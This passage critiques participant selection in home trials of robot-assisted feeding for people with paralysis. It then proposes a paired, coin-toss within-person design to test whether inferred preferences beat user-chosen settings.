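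The participants were not randomly chosen either. The ten people with paralysis could all speak or type, had almost no cognitive impairment and were comfortable with technology. The people in the two feeding trials at home had helped design the robots they tested and are listed among the papers' authors. Judging by their descriptions, the two who tried FEAST are probably also the two who tried the bite-timing system, so three home studies may include only three people.

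Researchers could learn more from the same number of people by comparing methods within one home. They could group ten meals into five pairs of similar meals, then toss a coin to decide which meal in each pair uses inferred preferences and which uses the person's own settings. If the methods were equally good, the person would prefer the same method in all five pairs only one time in 16. The result would apply only to that person, so researchers would have to repeat the trial with many others to learn how often inference helps.
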